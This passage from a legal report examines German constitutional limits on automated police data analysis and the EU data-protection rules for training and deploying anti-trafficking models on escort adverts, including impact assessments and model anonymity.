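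In Hesse, 2,099 people had access to the platform, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of these, they relied on the power to prevent future crimes, the part the court found unconstitutional. In the other 2,000, they were averting a danger.

Five people challenged Hesse's law and six challenged Hamburg's. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a Berlin organisation that brings test cases on civil liberties, filed the Hesse complaint together with civil-rights and computing groups, according to GFF's *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*. The complainants did not have to show that police had searched for them. Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at GFF, says in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (Kurz and Eickstädt, 2026) that people can challenge a secret-surveillance law directly if they are relatively likely to be affected, because they may never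 find out about the surveillance.

### Could police lawfully collect the data again?

The court relied on the right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over how others use data about them. Analysing stored data interferes with this right for everyone whose data the software uses, even if police collected the data lawfully.

A police authority may reuse data as a lead without fresh grounds for suspicion if it is still performing the same task and protecting the same legal interests, such as life or liberty. If the purpose or the authority changes, the court applies a test it developed in an earlier judgment on the Federal Criminal Police Office. For data from intrusive surveillance, the court asks whether the constitution would allow police to collect the data again for the new purpose by comparably intrusive means.

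If police tap a phone in a murder inquiry and hear about a stolen bicycle, they may not use the recording to find the thief, because they could not have tapped a phone for that purpose. They may use it to investigate a trafficker if the trafficking is comparably serious and the recording gives them a specific lead.

The test is less strict than its name suggests, because it compares the importance of the original and new purposes, not the strength of the evidence. Police can therefore reuse data from a phone tap without the evidence they would need to obtain a new one. But they may reuse data from bugged homes and hacked computers only if there is again an acute or at least an identifiable danger.

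### Why analysis needs a justification of its own

Meeting the purpose-limitation test isn't always enough. The Bundesverfassungsgericht explained that purpose limitation dates from a time when people read the files themselves and could read only a limited number. Software removes that limit. It can build a picture of someone's movements, habits and relationships from records that revealed little when they were in separate systems. It can also cast suspicion on people who have done nothing to cause it. The court therefore treated analysis as a separate intrusion, whose severity depends on the data and the method.

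| Feature of the platform | Lighter intrusion | Heavier intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | The state's own police | Intelligence services, foreign authorities, social networks |
| People included | Suspects and their close contacts | Witnesses, victims and bystanders as well |
| Adding data | By hand, for each search | Automatically |
| Starting point | A known name or number | An open search for unusual patterns |
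| Result | A match, or a dangerous place | A rating of how dangerous a person is |
| Program | A fixed number of simple steps | A system that learns and changes its own criteria |

The heavier the intrusion, the stronger the reason police need. Markus Löffelmann, a professor at a federal university for public administration, described this to the Bundestag in 2024 as a model of corresponding levels:

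- A serious intrusion requires an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, physical safety or liberty.
- For a less serious intrusion, one of the two can be enough. Police may act on an identifiable danger to a somewhat less important interest, or protect a particularly weighty interest before a danger is identifiable.
- If the software finds only what officers could realistically have found by slower manual work, or identifies only places, following the purpose rules may be sufficient.

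An identifiable danger requires facts about the individual case that show what kind of incident may happen, that it may happen within a foreseeable time, and that it would involve particular people whom police can at least target. General experience of how criminals behave doesn't count. Even at the lowest level, police may not analyse personal data without grounds.

A legislature that wants police to act earlier must therefore restrict the data or the method, and must put the main restrictions in the statute itself. It must specify which datasets police may include and whether they may add them automatically, limit how far the software works on its own, and expressly exclude self-learning systems. Police authorities can settle technical details but must publish their rules, because people who don't know about a search can't ask a court to clarify the law.

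### What the court struck down

The two laws contained almost none of these limits. Hesse and Hamburg argued that police did much less than the laws allowed and that the technology couldn't do everything the critics feared. The court judged the laws by what they permitted, since police could change their practice or buy better software without asking parliament.

Police in Hesse used their preventive power more narrowly than the law allowed. They said they used it only when they suspected that someone had already committed a serious crime and expected similar crimes to follow. The court thought a future law could build on this idea. But police also assumed that certain kinds of crime always led to more, and they routinely treated all the data on the platform as suitable for each search. The interior ministry said that nobody in the case-management system was "uninvolved", because police had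 recorded something about them. By that reasoning, police could search a person's data when looking for serious criminals even if that person had only witnessed a car accident.

Nor could police reliably filter out data from intrusive surveillance, because they weren't labelling records by their source.

The court declared Hamburg's preventive power void. It let Hesse keep using its version until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Until then, officers had to suspect a particularly serious crime, expect similar crimes that would endanger people or the state, and give written reasons. They could not use data from phone taps, undercover officers or similar measures.

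The court did not review the power to analyse data in response to an existing danger. It also left open whether the laws gave people enough legal protection or contained adequate safeguards for artificial intelligence, because the complainants had not argued these points in enough detail.

### The case for the platforms

Hesse's government told the court that terrorism and organised crime produce ever larger and more varied streams of data, which officers cannot search by conventional means, especially when time is short. When introducing the law, it said that officers could miss signs of imminent crimes because police data was held in separate systems. It pointed to the National Socialist Underground (NSU), a neo-Nazi group whose murders across Germany had exposed problems in how police shared information.

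The court accepted that preventing serious crime more effectively was a legitimate aim, and that no less intrusive method would produce the same information equally well. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, stressed that analysis remained possible in principle and promised a legal basis for his state's planned system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Dirk Peglow, chair of the detectives' union BDK, urged the states to legislate quickly. He complained that officers fighting criminal and terrorist networks were working as they had 20 years earlier while crime moved online.

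These are good reasons to let a detective search several databases at once, but weaker reasons to include everyone who has ever reported a theft. The 14,000 cases show only how often police used the platform, not how many crimes they prevented, so they can't show how many fewer crimes police would prevent under a stricter threshold.

### The laws that followed

Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, reports that after the judgment Hesse and Hamburg revised their laws, and other states and the federal government began to write their own. Hesse put Palantir's software into regular use in 2018 and North Rhine-Westphalia followed in May 2022, according to the magazine Blätter. By December 2026, police in four states were using it.

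The table draws partly on *Schlagwort*, a page of news summaries from netzpolitik.org, a site that is critical of police surveillance.

| Where | What legislators did | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse | Revised its law, then lifted limits on AI in December 2024 | GFF complained again in 2024; the case was still before the Constitutional Court on 1 December 2026 |
| Bavaria | Added Article 61a to its police act | GFF complained in July 2025 |
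| North Rhine-Westphalia | Changed its law in early 2026 | This ended GFF's complaint of 2022, but the state's data-protection commissioner doubts that the new rule is lawful |
| Berlin | Authorised automated analysis | The Left and the Greens asked Berlin's own constitutional court to review the law |
| Baden-Württemberg | Authorised automated analysis | Green party members voted to cancel the Palantir contract; the Green-led government kept it |
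| Saxony | Passed a police act with wide new surveillance powers | Civil-society groups and the state's data-protection commissioner had criticised the bill |
| Thuringia | Drafted a law | The Left could block it |

The Constitutional Court's next major ruling on police data analysis may well concern Hesse, and the court has asked the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, for its view. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) argue in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* that the revised Section 25a still allows almost any method, provided someone considers the results reliable and free of discrimination. They cite press research that police use hessenDATA about 15,000 times a year, or 60 times per working day, and infer that it has become an everyday tool. That is plausible but not certain, because police may search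 several times in one serious case.

#### The federal bills

German states write the police laws on preventing danger, while federal law governs most criminal investigations. Hesse's police therefore couldn't use Section 25a just to solve a past crime. In March 2026 the federal justice ministry proposed a legal basis for using automated analysis and internet image searches in investigations. Separate plans would give analysis powers to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police. They were still bills at the end of August, when Rohrbach (2026) criticised them in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* for leaving questions about discrimination, human control and legal protection unanswered. The Bundestag has passed a law on a different power, the use of AI cameras at railway stations.

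Under the ministries' drafts, police could compare a face with pictures on the internet and let private companies abroad do the comparison. GFF (2026) believes this is meant to allow the use of services such as PimEyes, a face search engine, which it considers incompatible with EU law. The government could reply that the AI Act's scraping ban doesn't apply, because an officer who submits one picture isn't creating or expanding a face database. The EDPB's objection to services like Clearview would still apply, since it holds that using such a database can't be strictly necessary.

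More than a dozen organisations also objected that the drafts require neither a judge's approval nor a human check of the results, according to the Humanistische Union's *Lex Palantir gefährdet Grundrechte*.

### The dispute over the new laws

In August and September 2026, lawyers and social scientists debated the new laws on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law.

#### Is merging the databases already a serious intrusion?

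Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that police seriously intrude on people's rights when they merge their databases into a permanent pool, even before they run any search. The pool includes data on victims, witnesses and bystanders. The existing and planned laws don't specify how serious a reason police need to store someone's data there or how long they may keep it, which in his view is enough to make them unconstitutional.

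The police can answer part of this. Hesse told the court in 2022 that its platform regularly synchronised with the original databases, so a record deleted there would disappear from the platform too. Its revised law also normally limits the storage of phone traffic data to two years. The court said an intrusion is lighter if the software compares data within seconds and police do nothing about people who don't match.

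But this answers only the objection about deletion dates. Police may be justified in keeping a witness's record in an accident file but not in a data pool used to find serious criminals. Kurz and colleagues report, again from press research, that after the 2023 judgment Hesse hid some results from its officers but kept processing the same data inside the system. If so, the software can still analyse a witness's data even when officers cannot see it. Botta's argument is therefore strong for platforms that copy everything in advance, and weaker for one that connects databases briefly for a single search. The court has not decided the point, because in 2023 it examined only the threshold for analysis.

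#### Do legislators use the options the court gave them?

In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of the court's detailed advice, especially on choosing which databases to include. Hesse's law supports their criticism. It lists seven broad kinds of police data, from case files to the contents of seized devices, and excludes only data from bugged homes and from secret searches of whole computers.

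Hesse adopted some of the court's ideas. Its law gives most officers access to only a little of the data and a few officers access to more, and it allows more complex analysis when the reason for it is more serious. This principle is sensible, but it doesn't settle which data or methods an officer may use in a robbery case, and Kurz and colleagues add that it is easy to get round in practice. In December 2024 the legislature also allowed AI, which removed one of the restrictions that the court requires if police are to act before a danger is identifiable. A law that allows self-learning software can still be constitutional, but it needs the strict threshold and special safeguards.

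#### Who controls software that belongs to a company?

Esposito and Egbert (2026), in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität*, explain that police find platforms like Palantir's attractive because police computer systems have grown over many years and are hard to connect, while a company can offer a finished product. The force may then come to depend on that company. In Saxony-Anhalt, for example, opposition politicians expected the state to choose Palantir as a temporary solution because nothing else would be available soon, according to *Schlagwort*.

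The critics disagree about the remedy. Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data-protection commissioner, wants open systems that outsiders can check and that are subject only to European law. He warns in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026) that without such systems, power is moving from citizens to the state and from the state to private firms. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff, in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* (2026), think the problem exists wherever the supplier is based. In their view, proprietary software removes delays and paperwork that also serve as checks on the police. For example, an officer who can open every file from her desk may not have to explain why she wants one, as she would if she had to request it from another department.

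Both concerns are reasonable, but they call for different measures. A European supplier would reduce the risk of foreign access, which the court also mentioned, but would not limit officers' searches. Requiring a case number and a reason for each search would help limit them, whoever wrote the program.

Outside inspection of police data-analysis software is difficult. The Fraunhofer institute SIT examined Palantir's software for Bavaria for €430,000. According to Kurz and colleagues, the institute could assess the software only at one moment and could not estimate how often it produced false matches. Palantir has since updated the software, so the version in use is probably different. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, adds that a parliament can't hold ministers to account for software without enough information about how it works.

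### Is the German test stricter than the LED?

The court applied the German constitution, so its judgment does not bind courts in other EU states. Some of the German requirements go further than the LED, which allows stricter national rules, while others define more precisely the duties that police have everywhere in the EU.

| Requirement in the judgment | Comparison with the LED |
|---|---|
| An identifiable danger before a serious analysis | Stricter: the LED requires necessity and proportionality but sets no fixed level of danger |
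| The test of hypothetical new collection | Stricter: Article 4(2) doesn't ask how intrusively police first obtained the data |
| Main limits in an act of parliament | Stricter: the LED accepts a decree if the national constitution does |
| No self-learning systems below the danger threshold | Stricter: the LED contains no such rule |
| Less intrusion on people who aren't suspects | Makes Article 6 concrete, which requires police to distinguish between groups |
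| Labels and access rights that enforce the purpose | Makes purpose limitation and data protection by design concrete |
| Written reasons for each analysis | Goes somewhat beyond Article 25, under which logs must show why someone consulted data |

The differences may be smaller in practice, because the Court of Justice also expects stronger reasons for more serious intrusions. The German test would probably have produced the same result in the Lithuanian telecoms case, for example.

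The LED is stricter than the Constitutional Court on sensitive data. The court treated leaving out biometric data as one of several ways to make an analysis less intrusive. Article 10 of the LED allows police to process sensitive data only where strictly necessary, however serious the danger. This could matter in Hesse, where psychiatric hospitals must now tell police when they release some patients they consider dangerous to others. Kurz and colleagues warn that this information can enter the platform. Even if Hesse's threshold satisfies the German constitution, police would still have to show that analysing health data is strictly necessary.

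### Adding the adverts to a police platform

Suppose the invented unit works in a German state with a law like Hesse's and wants to load its 200,000 adverts into the platform. Kurz and colleagues point out that Hesse's law forbids a direct internet connection but lets police import stored internet data of any kind or amount. The wording might therefore allow the import, if police had a legal basis for copying the adverts.

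The test of hypothetical new collection would cause few problems for the adverts, since copying a public page is much less intrusive than tapping a phone. It matters more for the police files they would be compared with. If one advert contains a number from a tapped call in a drugs case, and officers already suspect trafficking, the recording may give them a specific lead. They could not claim such a lead for a comparison of every recording with all 200,000 adverts. The software would also need labels showing which records came from phone taps, so the unit could not start until somebody had added them.

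The analysis would then need its own justification. It would cover thousands of women whom nobody suspects, reveal their sex work and travel, and search for patterns without starting from a known person. Rating each poster as a possible trafficker would make the intrusion more serious. The unit could therefore run the analysis only if there were an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest. Trafficking threatens such an interest because it takes away people's liberty. But the belief that some traffickers must be using these websites rests on general experience, which the court does not accept as enough to establish a danger.

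The position changes if a woman escapes and tells police that a man is holding two other women and advertising them under a certain number. Officers then know what is happening and have a way to find the people involved. They could search the adverts and police files for that number and follow the connections.

Police who want to search before they have such a statement need a much narrower law. It could let them compare coded phone numbers from the adverts with those of people already suspected of trafficking. An officer would load the adverts for one search and record the reason, and the software would show only matches and discard the rest at once. The law would exclude risk scores, facial data and self-learning programs. Because the search would protect people's liberty and reveal little about anyone else, it might be constitutional without an identifiable danger, though no court has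 tested such a design.

This search would miss traffickers whom police don't yet suspect. Including the case-management system would find some of them, but it would also place a woman's report of a stolen handbag next to her escort adverts. The unit should leave that system out unless facts in a particular case give it a reason to search there.

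## Which rules apply when adverts or police files are used to train a model?

A developer has to train linking and scoring software before police can use it. The developer gives the model thousands of examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the known ones. A linking model might be trained on adverts that share a phone number, while a scoring model is trained on adverts that police have already investigated. In both cases, the developer processes data about real people, most of whom will never know their data was used.

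The law depends on who trains the model and for what purpose.

| Who trains the model | Law | Legal basis | When the position changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university or company that copies adverts for its own project | GDPR | A public research task, or a company's legitimate interests, plus an exception for sensitive data | Police use the dataset or model in an investigation, so the LED covers that use |
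| A police force that uses its own files | LED or GDPR, depending on the purpose and national law | A law that authorises the training | Officers run the model on live cases, so the LED clearly applies |
| A company that follows police instructions | The same law as for the police | The police force's own basis, plus a contract | The company uses the data for its own products and needs its own basis under the GDPR |

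### Universities and companies that copy adverts

A university isn't a competent authority merely because its research might help the police, so the GDPR applies. A Dutch university must follow the GDPR even when studying American adverts, because the regulation covers the activities of organisations established in the EU wherever the people concerned live.

A public university can usually rely on its research task if national law gives it one. A software company would more often rely on legitimate interests, for which the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out three steps. The company must identify a lawful, precise and real interest, show that it can't pursue that interest less intrusively, and check that the interests of the people concerned, including their reasonable expectations, don't outweigh its own. A woman who advertises to clients on an escort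 site probably doesn't expect a software company to study her spelling.

Neither basis is enough for sensitive data, because Article 9 of the GDPR also requires an exception to its ban on processing them. The exception for scientific research applies only if EU or national law provides for it with safeguards, and a company can't assume that developing a product counts as scientific research. The ban can also cover adverts that contain nothing sensitive. The EDPB recalls that if a company collects sensitive and other data together in bulk and can't separate them when it collects them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

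Article 89 of the GDPR requires researchers to have safeguards for data minimisation, such as pseudonymisation, and to use data that don't identify anyone if that is enough for the study. If they meet these conditions, Article 5 treats research as compatible with the original purpose of collection and permits longer storage. Article 14 excuses researchers from informing each person if that would take disproportionate effort. National law may also limit rights such as access and objection.

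The EDPS thinks researchers should still apply the ordinary compatibility test despite the presumption of compatibility, according to *Between GDPR and Law Enforcement Directive in Security Research* (Aidinlis, Barnard-Wills and colleagues, 2024). In April 2026 the EDPB adopted more detailed draft guidelines on scientific research and invited comments until 25 June, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

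### Is building a tool part of detecting crime?

Suppose the invented unit wants to train a linking model on closed trafficking files. Article 4(3) of the LED allows scientific use for criminal-law purposes, with safeguards. Article 9(2) applies the GDPR to research that a police force does for other tasks. Either law can therefore cover research, and which one applies depends on what the research is for.

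On a broad reading, building a tool to detect trafficking is part of detecting trafficking. Recital 27 partly supports this reading, since it states that police may need data from particular cases to understand criminal activity more generally. Some national laws go further. Romania's police act lists research into better police methods among police tasks, and the Romanian law implementing the LED lets police reuse data for research with a criminal-law purpose. Irish law also allows such research, including with sensitive data, if there are safeguards.

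On a narrow reading, detecting a crime means finding out that one has happened. An officer who tests whether software can recognise a writing style does not learn about any particular crime, and the tool may never work. Aidinlis and colleagues think research is too different from investigation or detection to count as either. They accept that a broad reading of "prevention" could include research, but only where national law supports this and provides safeguards. Otherwise they would apply the GDPR. Estonia comes closer to this approach. Its police use the general research rules, which normally require pseudonymised data, and they need approval from an ethics committee or the supervisory authority to study sensitive data.

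All but one of these writers work for Trilateral Research, and EU security projects funded their work. They know the practical problems well, but they have an interest in rules that let such projects go ahead. That interest makes their preference for the GDPR more persuasive, because the GDPR is usually the more demanding law for police. For example, it includes a right to object, which the LED lacks.

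Whether the Directive or the GDPR applies probably depends on how close the training is to police work. If officers already use a linking tool and an engineer adjusts its threshold after they report mistakes, the adjustment is part of detection, which the Directive covers. If a force wants to find out whether writing style can identify people, the GDPR fits better unless national law clearly says otherwise. Whichever applies, the force needs a law that allows the new use of its files. The Court of Justice treated prosecution as a new purpose for data from an investigation, and training a model is further removed from the original case than prosecution is.

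A project can also train a model and use it in policing at the same time. In the Dutch city of Roermond, police used sensors and police records to score passing vehicles for signs of pickpocketing and shoplifting gangs, then decided whether to intervene. According to Amnesty International, whose report Aidinlis and colleagues cite, the project also used the data to train its algorithms. Police could not have treated such a project as research alone, because drivers could be stopped.

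### When a company trains the model for the police

Only a competent authority can be a controller under the LED, so a company that trains a model on police files will normally be a processor, bound by contract to act only on the force's instructions. Aidinlis and colleagues recommend the same arrangement when the GDPR applies. A company that shared control would need its own legal basis, and Article 10 of the GDPR restricts who may handle data about criminal offences.

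The company still has these duties if the police can identify the people in the coded files, even if its own staff can't. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, a processor must look at the data from the controller's point of view, so the files contain personal data for the company too.

A practical weakness of this arrangement is that the company often understands the project much better than the police do. A force may formally make every decision but approve a design that nobody there can assess. The force should at least find out which files the company needs, whether artificial examples would do instead, and what the company will keep afterwards.

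If the company uses the files to improve a product for other customers, it is pursuing its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use. It would struggle to find a legal basis for using police files this way. The same problem arises if it keeps a trained model that still contains personal data, so the contract should say who may keep the model as well as require the company to delete the files.

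### What the Maastricht checklist found

Saxena's thesis includes a questionnaire, developed with three colleagues, for people who build software that recognises authors. The thesis tests the questions on *IDTraffickers* (2023), Saxena's earlier dataset of Backpage adverts from 41 cities in 14 US states.

| Subject | What the checklist found | What changes when police run the model under the LED |
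|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The research doesn't say whether anyone made one | Police must assess their own use if it is likely to be high-risk |
| Phone numbers and emails | Masked, but writing style may still identify someone | Police can compare the results with unmasked adverts and their own files |
| Storage | No details of storage practices, though a research portal controls access | Police need dates for deletion or review, and logs of who consulted the data |
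| Notice | No mention of informing the people concerned | Police must publish general information, but may withhold details to protect a case |
| Consent and opt-outs | Recommended as extra protection | Police can't use consent as their legal basis, and the LED gives no general right to object |
| Continued relevance | No regular review mentioned | Police must be able to show that they still need the data |

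Saxena deserves credit for a checklist that exposes gaps in his own work. But the checklist covers only what the researchers published, so a missing statement doesn't prove that the university made no impact assessment or had no storage plan. The thesis's legal reasoning is less careful in places. It suggests that impact assessments may serve as exemptions for research under Article 89, which contains no such exemption. It also treats combating trafficking as a possible scientific purpose. Combating trafficking is a good reason to do research, but that aim doesn't make an activity scientific, since police raids share it.

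Consent is a poor solution even under the GDPR. The researchers would have to contact thousands of people through old phone numbers, and a trafficker might answer. Those who agreed might also write differently from those who didn't, which would distort the model. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) say that private bodies generally can't rely on consent for scraping at scale, according to *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. The draft also says these bodies must publish detailed privacy notices and let people opt out before collection.

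These guidelines cover models that generate content such as text or images, so they apply to a linking model only by analogy. They are also still a draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026. They still help explain why the timing of an opt-out matters. According to Privacy World's legal commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the EDPB admits in the draft that developers can't easily make a model unlearn something. If a woman objects after training, the university can delete her adverts from the dataset, but it may have to retrain the model to remove their influence.

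Once police use the model to look for crime, allowing people to opt out would defeat much of the model's purpose, because traffickers could opt out too. A list of people who had opted out would be a new list of probable sex workers. Protection has to come from other rules, such as a specific statute, strict necessity and early deletion. Even if Maastricht trained its model in full compliance with the GDPR, that would not give police any of these safeguards, and a police force would still need its own legal basis to run the model on the 200,000 adverts.

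### When does a trained model contain personal data?

A trained model normally stores parameters rather than a readable copy of each advert. A developer might therefore argue that it contains only statistics, and that nobody's rights are affected once the original adverts are gone. The EDPB rejected that as a general rule in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, given all the means that someone might reasonably use:

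- a person extracts data about the people in the training set from the model;
- a person obtains such data by asking the model questions, whether or not they intend to.

Whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous has to be assessed case by case, except that a model designed to provide information about the people whose data trained it can't be anonymous. The opinion's example is software trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

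#### Recognising known posters

Saxena's models do two jobs, and the applicable rules may differ between them. In one, the model attributes an advert to one of the posters in its training data. Its output is information about that person, so the exception very probably applies.

The EDPB's draft on anonymisation doesn't require a name. It is enough that someone can distinguish a person from others and treat her differently. An answer that gives only "poster 812" can therefore meet this test, even if nobody at the university knows who that is.

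The objection is somewhat stronger since *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), in which the Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. A university that cannot realistically trace poster 812 might claim that the model is anonymous in its hands. That claim fails if the university is likely to give the model to police who can trace her. According to the draft, the transfer then involves personal data, and the data indirectly become personal for the university too.

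#### Comparing new posters

In the other use, the model compares adverts by posters it has never seen and estimates whether the same person wrote them. It isn't meant to reveal anything about the people in its training data, so the ordinary test applies. One danger is that an attacker could work out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Being in a set of escort adverts suggests that the person sold sex, whereas being in most other datasets might reveal little.

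The EDPB's draft describes a comparison that could help show whether a model is anonymous. The developer trains the model once with a woman's adverts and once without them. If both versions link her new adverts equally well, the result comes from what the model has learned about writing in general. If only the version trained on her adverts can link the new ones, it has retained something about her. Testing a sample of the people who posted adverts this way would provide useful evidence, but it wouldn't prove the model anonymous, because the risk must be insignificant for everyone in the data.

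The LED would still apply to the unit even if the model were anonymous, because the adverts the unit compares are personal data, and so is the conclusion that one woman wrote them.

#### Why masking isn't enough

Masking removes the phone number and email address but leaves the spelling, punctuation and favourite phrases that the model learns from. The model would not work if masking removed those too.

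The masked dataset has the same problem. It still shows which adverts belong together, and a set of 20 adverts by one poster is almost certainly unique. Anyone with another copy of the adverts could search for an unusual sentence and find the original phone number. Police are especially likely to succeed because they can legally demand information and may have access to an archive such as Memex. Masking is still worth doing because it protects people from a curious researcher or a small leak, but it is pseudonymisation, so data-protection law still applies.

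#### Models trained on unlawfully copied data

Under Opinion 28/2024, an organisation that deploys a model containing personal data should first check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully, for example by looking at the source and at any court rulings. If the model is truly anonymous, an earlier breach by the developer shouldn't affect its later use. The opinion interprets the GDPR, but the LED also makes police responsible for showing that their processing is lawful, so they have good reason to make the same check before buying a model. A supplier's statement that it "masked" the adverts doesn't show that it obtained them lawfully or that the model is anonymous.

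### Europol's rules for training

Europol adopted the broad reading for its own work in *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools* (2021), an internal policy it has published with parts blacked out. The policy treats training as preparation for operational analysis, which supports particular criminal investigations, and so relies on the same legal basis for both. It excludes predictive policing, automated decisions and more exploratory research.

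That reasoning makes sense for a tool that analysts need for data they have already received. It becomes less convincing as the link with an investigation weakens, since almost any software might one day support an investigation. The policy's main safeguards are practical:

- Developers must consider pseudonymisation, since a simple model may not need every personal detail during training.
- They check the data for bias. If they can't reduce or even measure it, they must decide whether the model is still fit for use.
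- Staff check every result before it enters an analysis, and record mistakes so that developers can retrain the model.
- Europol logs access to the data and reviews within three years whether it still needs a training set.

No check can ensure "faultless" output, although the policy claims that human checks do. Elsewhere it more realistically accepts that a tool for finding rare pictures of torture may be useful despite low accuracy. Staff can see whether the software was right by looking at the picture, but they often couldn't check an estimate that two strangers' adverts have the same author.

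In 2022, legislators gave Europol a separate power for research and innovation through Regulation 2022/991. The new Article 33a of the Europol Regulation lets the agency use personal data in a research project only if this is strictly necessary and duly justified. The executive director must approve each project in advance, and Europol must inform the EDPS before it starts. Staff work on a temporary copy in an isolated system. They may not pass the data on or use the results to take measures against the people concerned, and they must erase the copy when the project ends.

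This article is a good model for national laws because it separates training a model from investigating people. If a researcher at Europol noticed a likely trafficker in the training data, the article would bar Europol from using the project itself to investigate him. Without such a rule, a police force could call a search of everyone's data "training" and then follow up whatever it found. The restriction may still seem perverse when a victim is in danger.

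### German rules on testing and training

Section 37a of Hamburg's law on police data processing allows police to train and test learning systems with personal data they already hold, outside purely scientific research. They may do so where they need unaltered data, or where they can't anonymise or pseudonymise the data without disproportionate effort.

An express rule is better than a general clause, because the public can see that police may use their data in this way. The condition about effort is the weak point, because masking free text is slow and unreliable, and police could often say that it would take too much work. The files with the most text also tend to reveal the most about victims and witnesses. For sensitive data, saving staff time would not meet the LED's strict necessity test.

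The Federal Constitutional Court's test of hypothetical new collection also makes it hard to justify training on data from intrusive surveillance, because police could never tap a phone to train software. A government might reply that training has much milder consequences than an investigation, especially if no officer listens to the recordings. The court's 2023 judgment on data-analysis platforms doesn't settle this, because it concerned searches for information about people. A cautious legislature would keep data from phone taps and bugged homes out of training.

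### Training on the 200,000 adverts

The invented unit already has a large collection of adverts, so its engineers will probably want to train a model on it. A statute that allows copying and linking adverts doesn't clearly allow training. If the legislature adds training as a purpose, the unit still has to explain why it needs real adverts, and how many. It could start with a model trained on ordinary text and test whether 5,000 adverts improve it as much as 200,000.

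Training also conflicts with the 60-day deletion period suggested earlier for unmatched adverts. Before the originals expire, the unit could move a small masked sample into a separate system with its own end date and no connection to police searches. It shouldn't exempt the whole collection from deletion just because keeping it might improve the next version of the model. If the finished model can still reveal something about the people in the sample, the unit must set an end date for the model as well.

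A defendant may later need to know what data the model was trained on. Europol's policy is to archive training data until the prosecution is over, in case a court asks for them. If the unit did the same, it could end up keeping thousands of unrelated women's adverts for years because of one trial. It would be less intrusive to keep the exact version of the model, its test results and a description of the sample, and to preserve the adverts themselves only if a court might need them to check a disputed link. The court could then give an independent expert access without giving the adverts to the defendant.

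## What must be checked before a tool is used, and what happens when the rules are broken?

A record of which model linked two adverts helps a court after something has gone wrong, but the LED also requires police to look for problems before they use a tool. They must build data protection into it (Article 20), assess its risks (Article 27) and sometimes consult the supervisory authority (Article 28). Once officers start using the tool, it must log what they do (Article 25).

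### Design and impact assessment

Article 20 applies from the moment a force decides how it will process data. For the invented unit, that is when it writes the specification or chooses a supplier, before officers first log in. The force may consider cost, but under recital 53 it shouldn't decide on economic grounds alone. If a supplier charges extra to replace phone numbers with codes, the price alone isn't a sufficient reason to leave the numbers visible.

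Such protection is much harder to add later. One supervisory authority told the EDPB that many police databases hold suspects, victims and witnesses in a single file, and that the law doesn't specify how to separate them. A new advert database could have a separate label for each group from the start.

Article 27 requires an impact assessment if processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, particularly if it uses new technology. The unit's project needs one because it profiles thousands of people using data about their sex lives. The assessment must at least describe the processing, assess the risks and set out the measures that will reduce them. It covers the system as a whole, so the unit doesn't need a new one for every advert or case.

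The GDPR also requires an assessment of necessity and proportionality, and consultation of the people affected where appropriate. Article 27 of the LED mentions neither. The first omission makes little difference, because police must be able to show necessity anyway. The lack of consultation matters more, because sex workers could tell the unit why a woman might give two ages in two adverts, or what happens when police knock on her door. Police can discuss the project's aims and consequences without revealing what raises a score, so consultation need not teach traffickers how to avoid detection.

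For the 200,000 adverts, the assessment should contain at least the following.

| Subject | What the unit should write down |
|---|---|
| Processing | The websites, the data it copies, the version of each model, the police files it searches and everyone who receives the list |
| Necessity | How many victims the tool found in a trial, compared with a search that started from known victims' phone numbers |
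| Mistakes | The share of flags that were right, what the unit knows about missed victims, and error rates for different groups |
| Harm | Eviction or deportation after a police visit, false links between strangers, a leak that exposes someone's sex work |
| Protection | Coded phone numbers, deletion dates, limits on access, and a check by an officer before anyone acts |
| Stopping point | The result that would make the force switch the tool off |

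Forces tend to leave a stopping point out of their assessments, but without one an assessment can easily become a justification for a decision already made. The unit might decide to stop scoring if officers find supporting facts for fewer than 25 of the first 500 flags they check. The right number is debatable, but the unit should choose it before it sees the results and becomes attached to the tool. It should also reassess the risks whenever engineers change the model substantially.

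Police have little practical help with these checks. Some authorities that supervise courts told the EDPB that they had no risk-analysis tools designed for the LED, unlike those available for the GDPR. Five national authorities asked for guidance on police use of AI and on criteria for impact assessments.

### When must police consult the supervisory authority?

Article 28 requires a force to consult the supervisory authority before processing personal data that will form part of a new filing system (a structured set of personal data). The duty applies if the impact assessment shows a high risk that the force hasn't reduced, or if the type of processing is itself high-risk, especially because it uses new technology. The unit should therefore consult the authority even if it believes its safeguards are good.

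A force might try to avoid this by loading the adverts into an existing police platform and arguing that it has created no new filing system. That argument is weak because the adverts would still be a new set of data that officers could search. It is stronger if the force only adds a scoring model to adverts it already holds. A national authority can prevent the dispute by publishing a list of operations that require consultation, but according to the EDPB, only eight of the 27 had one.

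If the authority thinks the project would break the law, it has six weeks to give written advice, or a month longer for a complex case. It can also use its other powers, including a ban. Under the LED, silence doesn't count as approval, so the force remains responsible if the authority doesn't reply.

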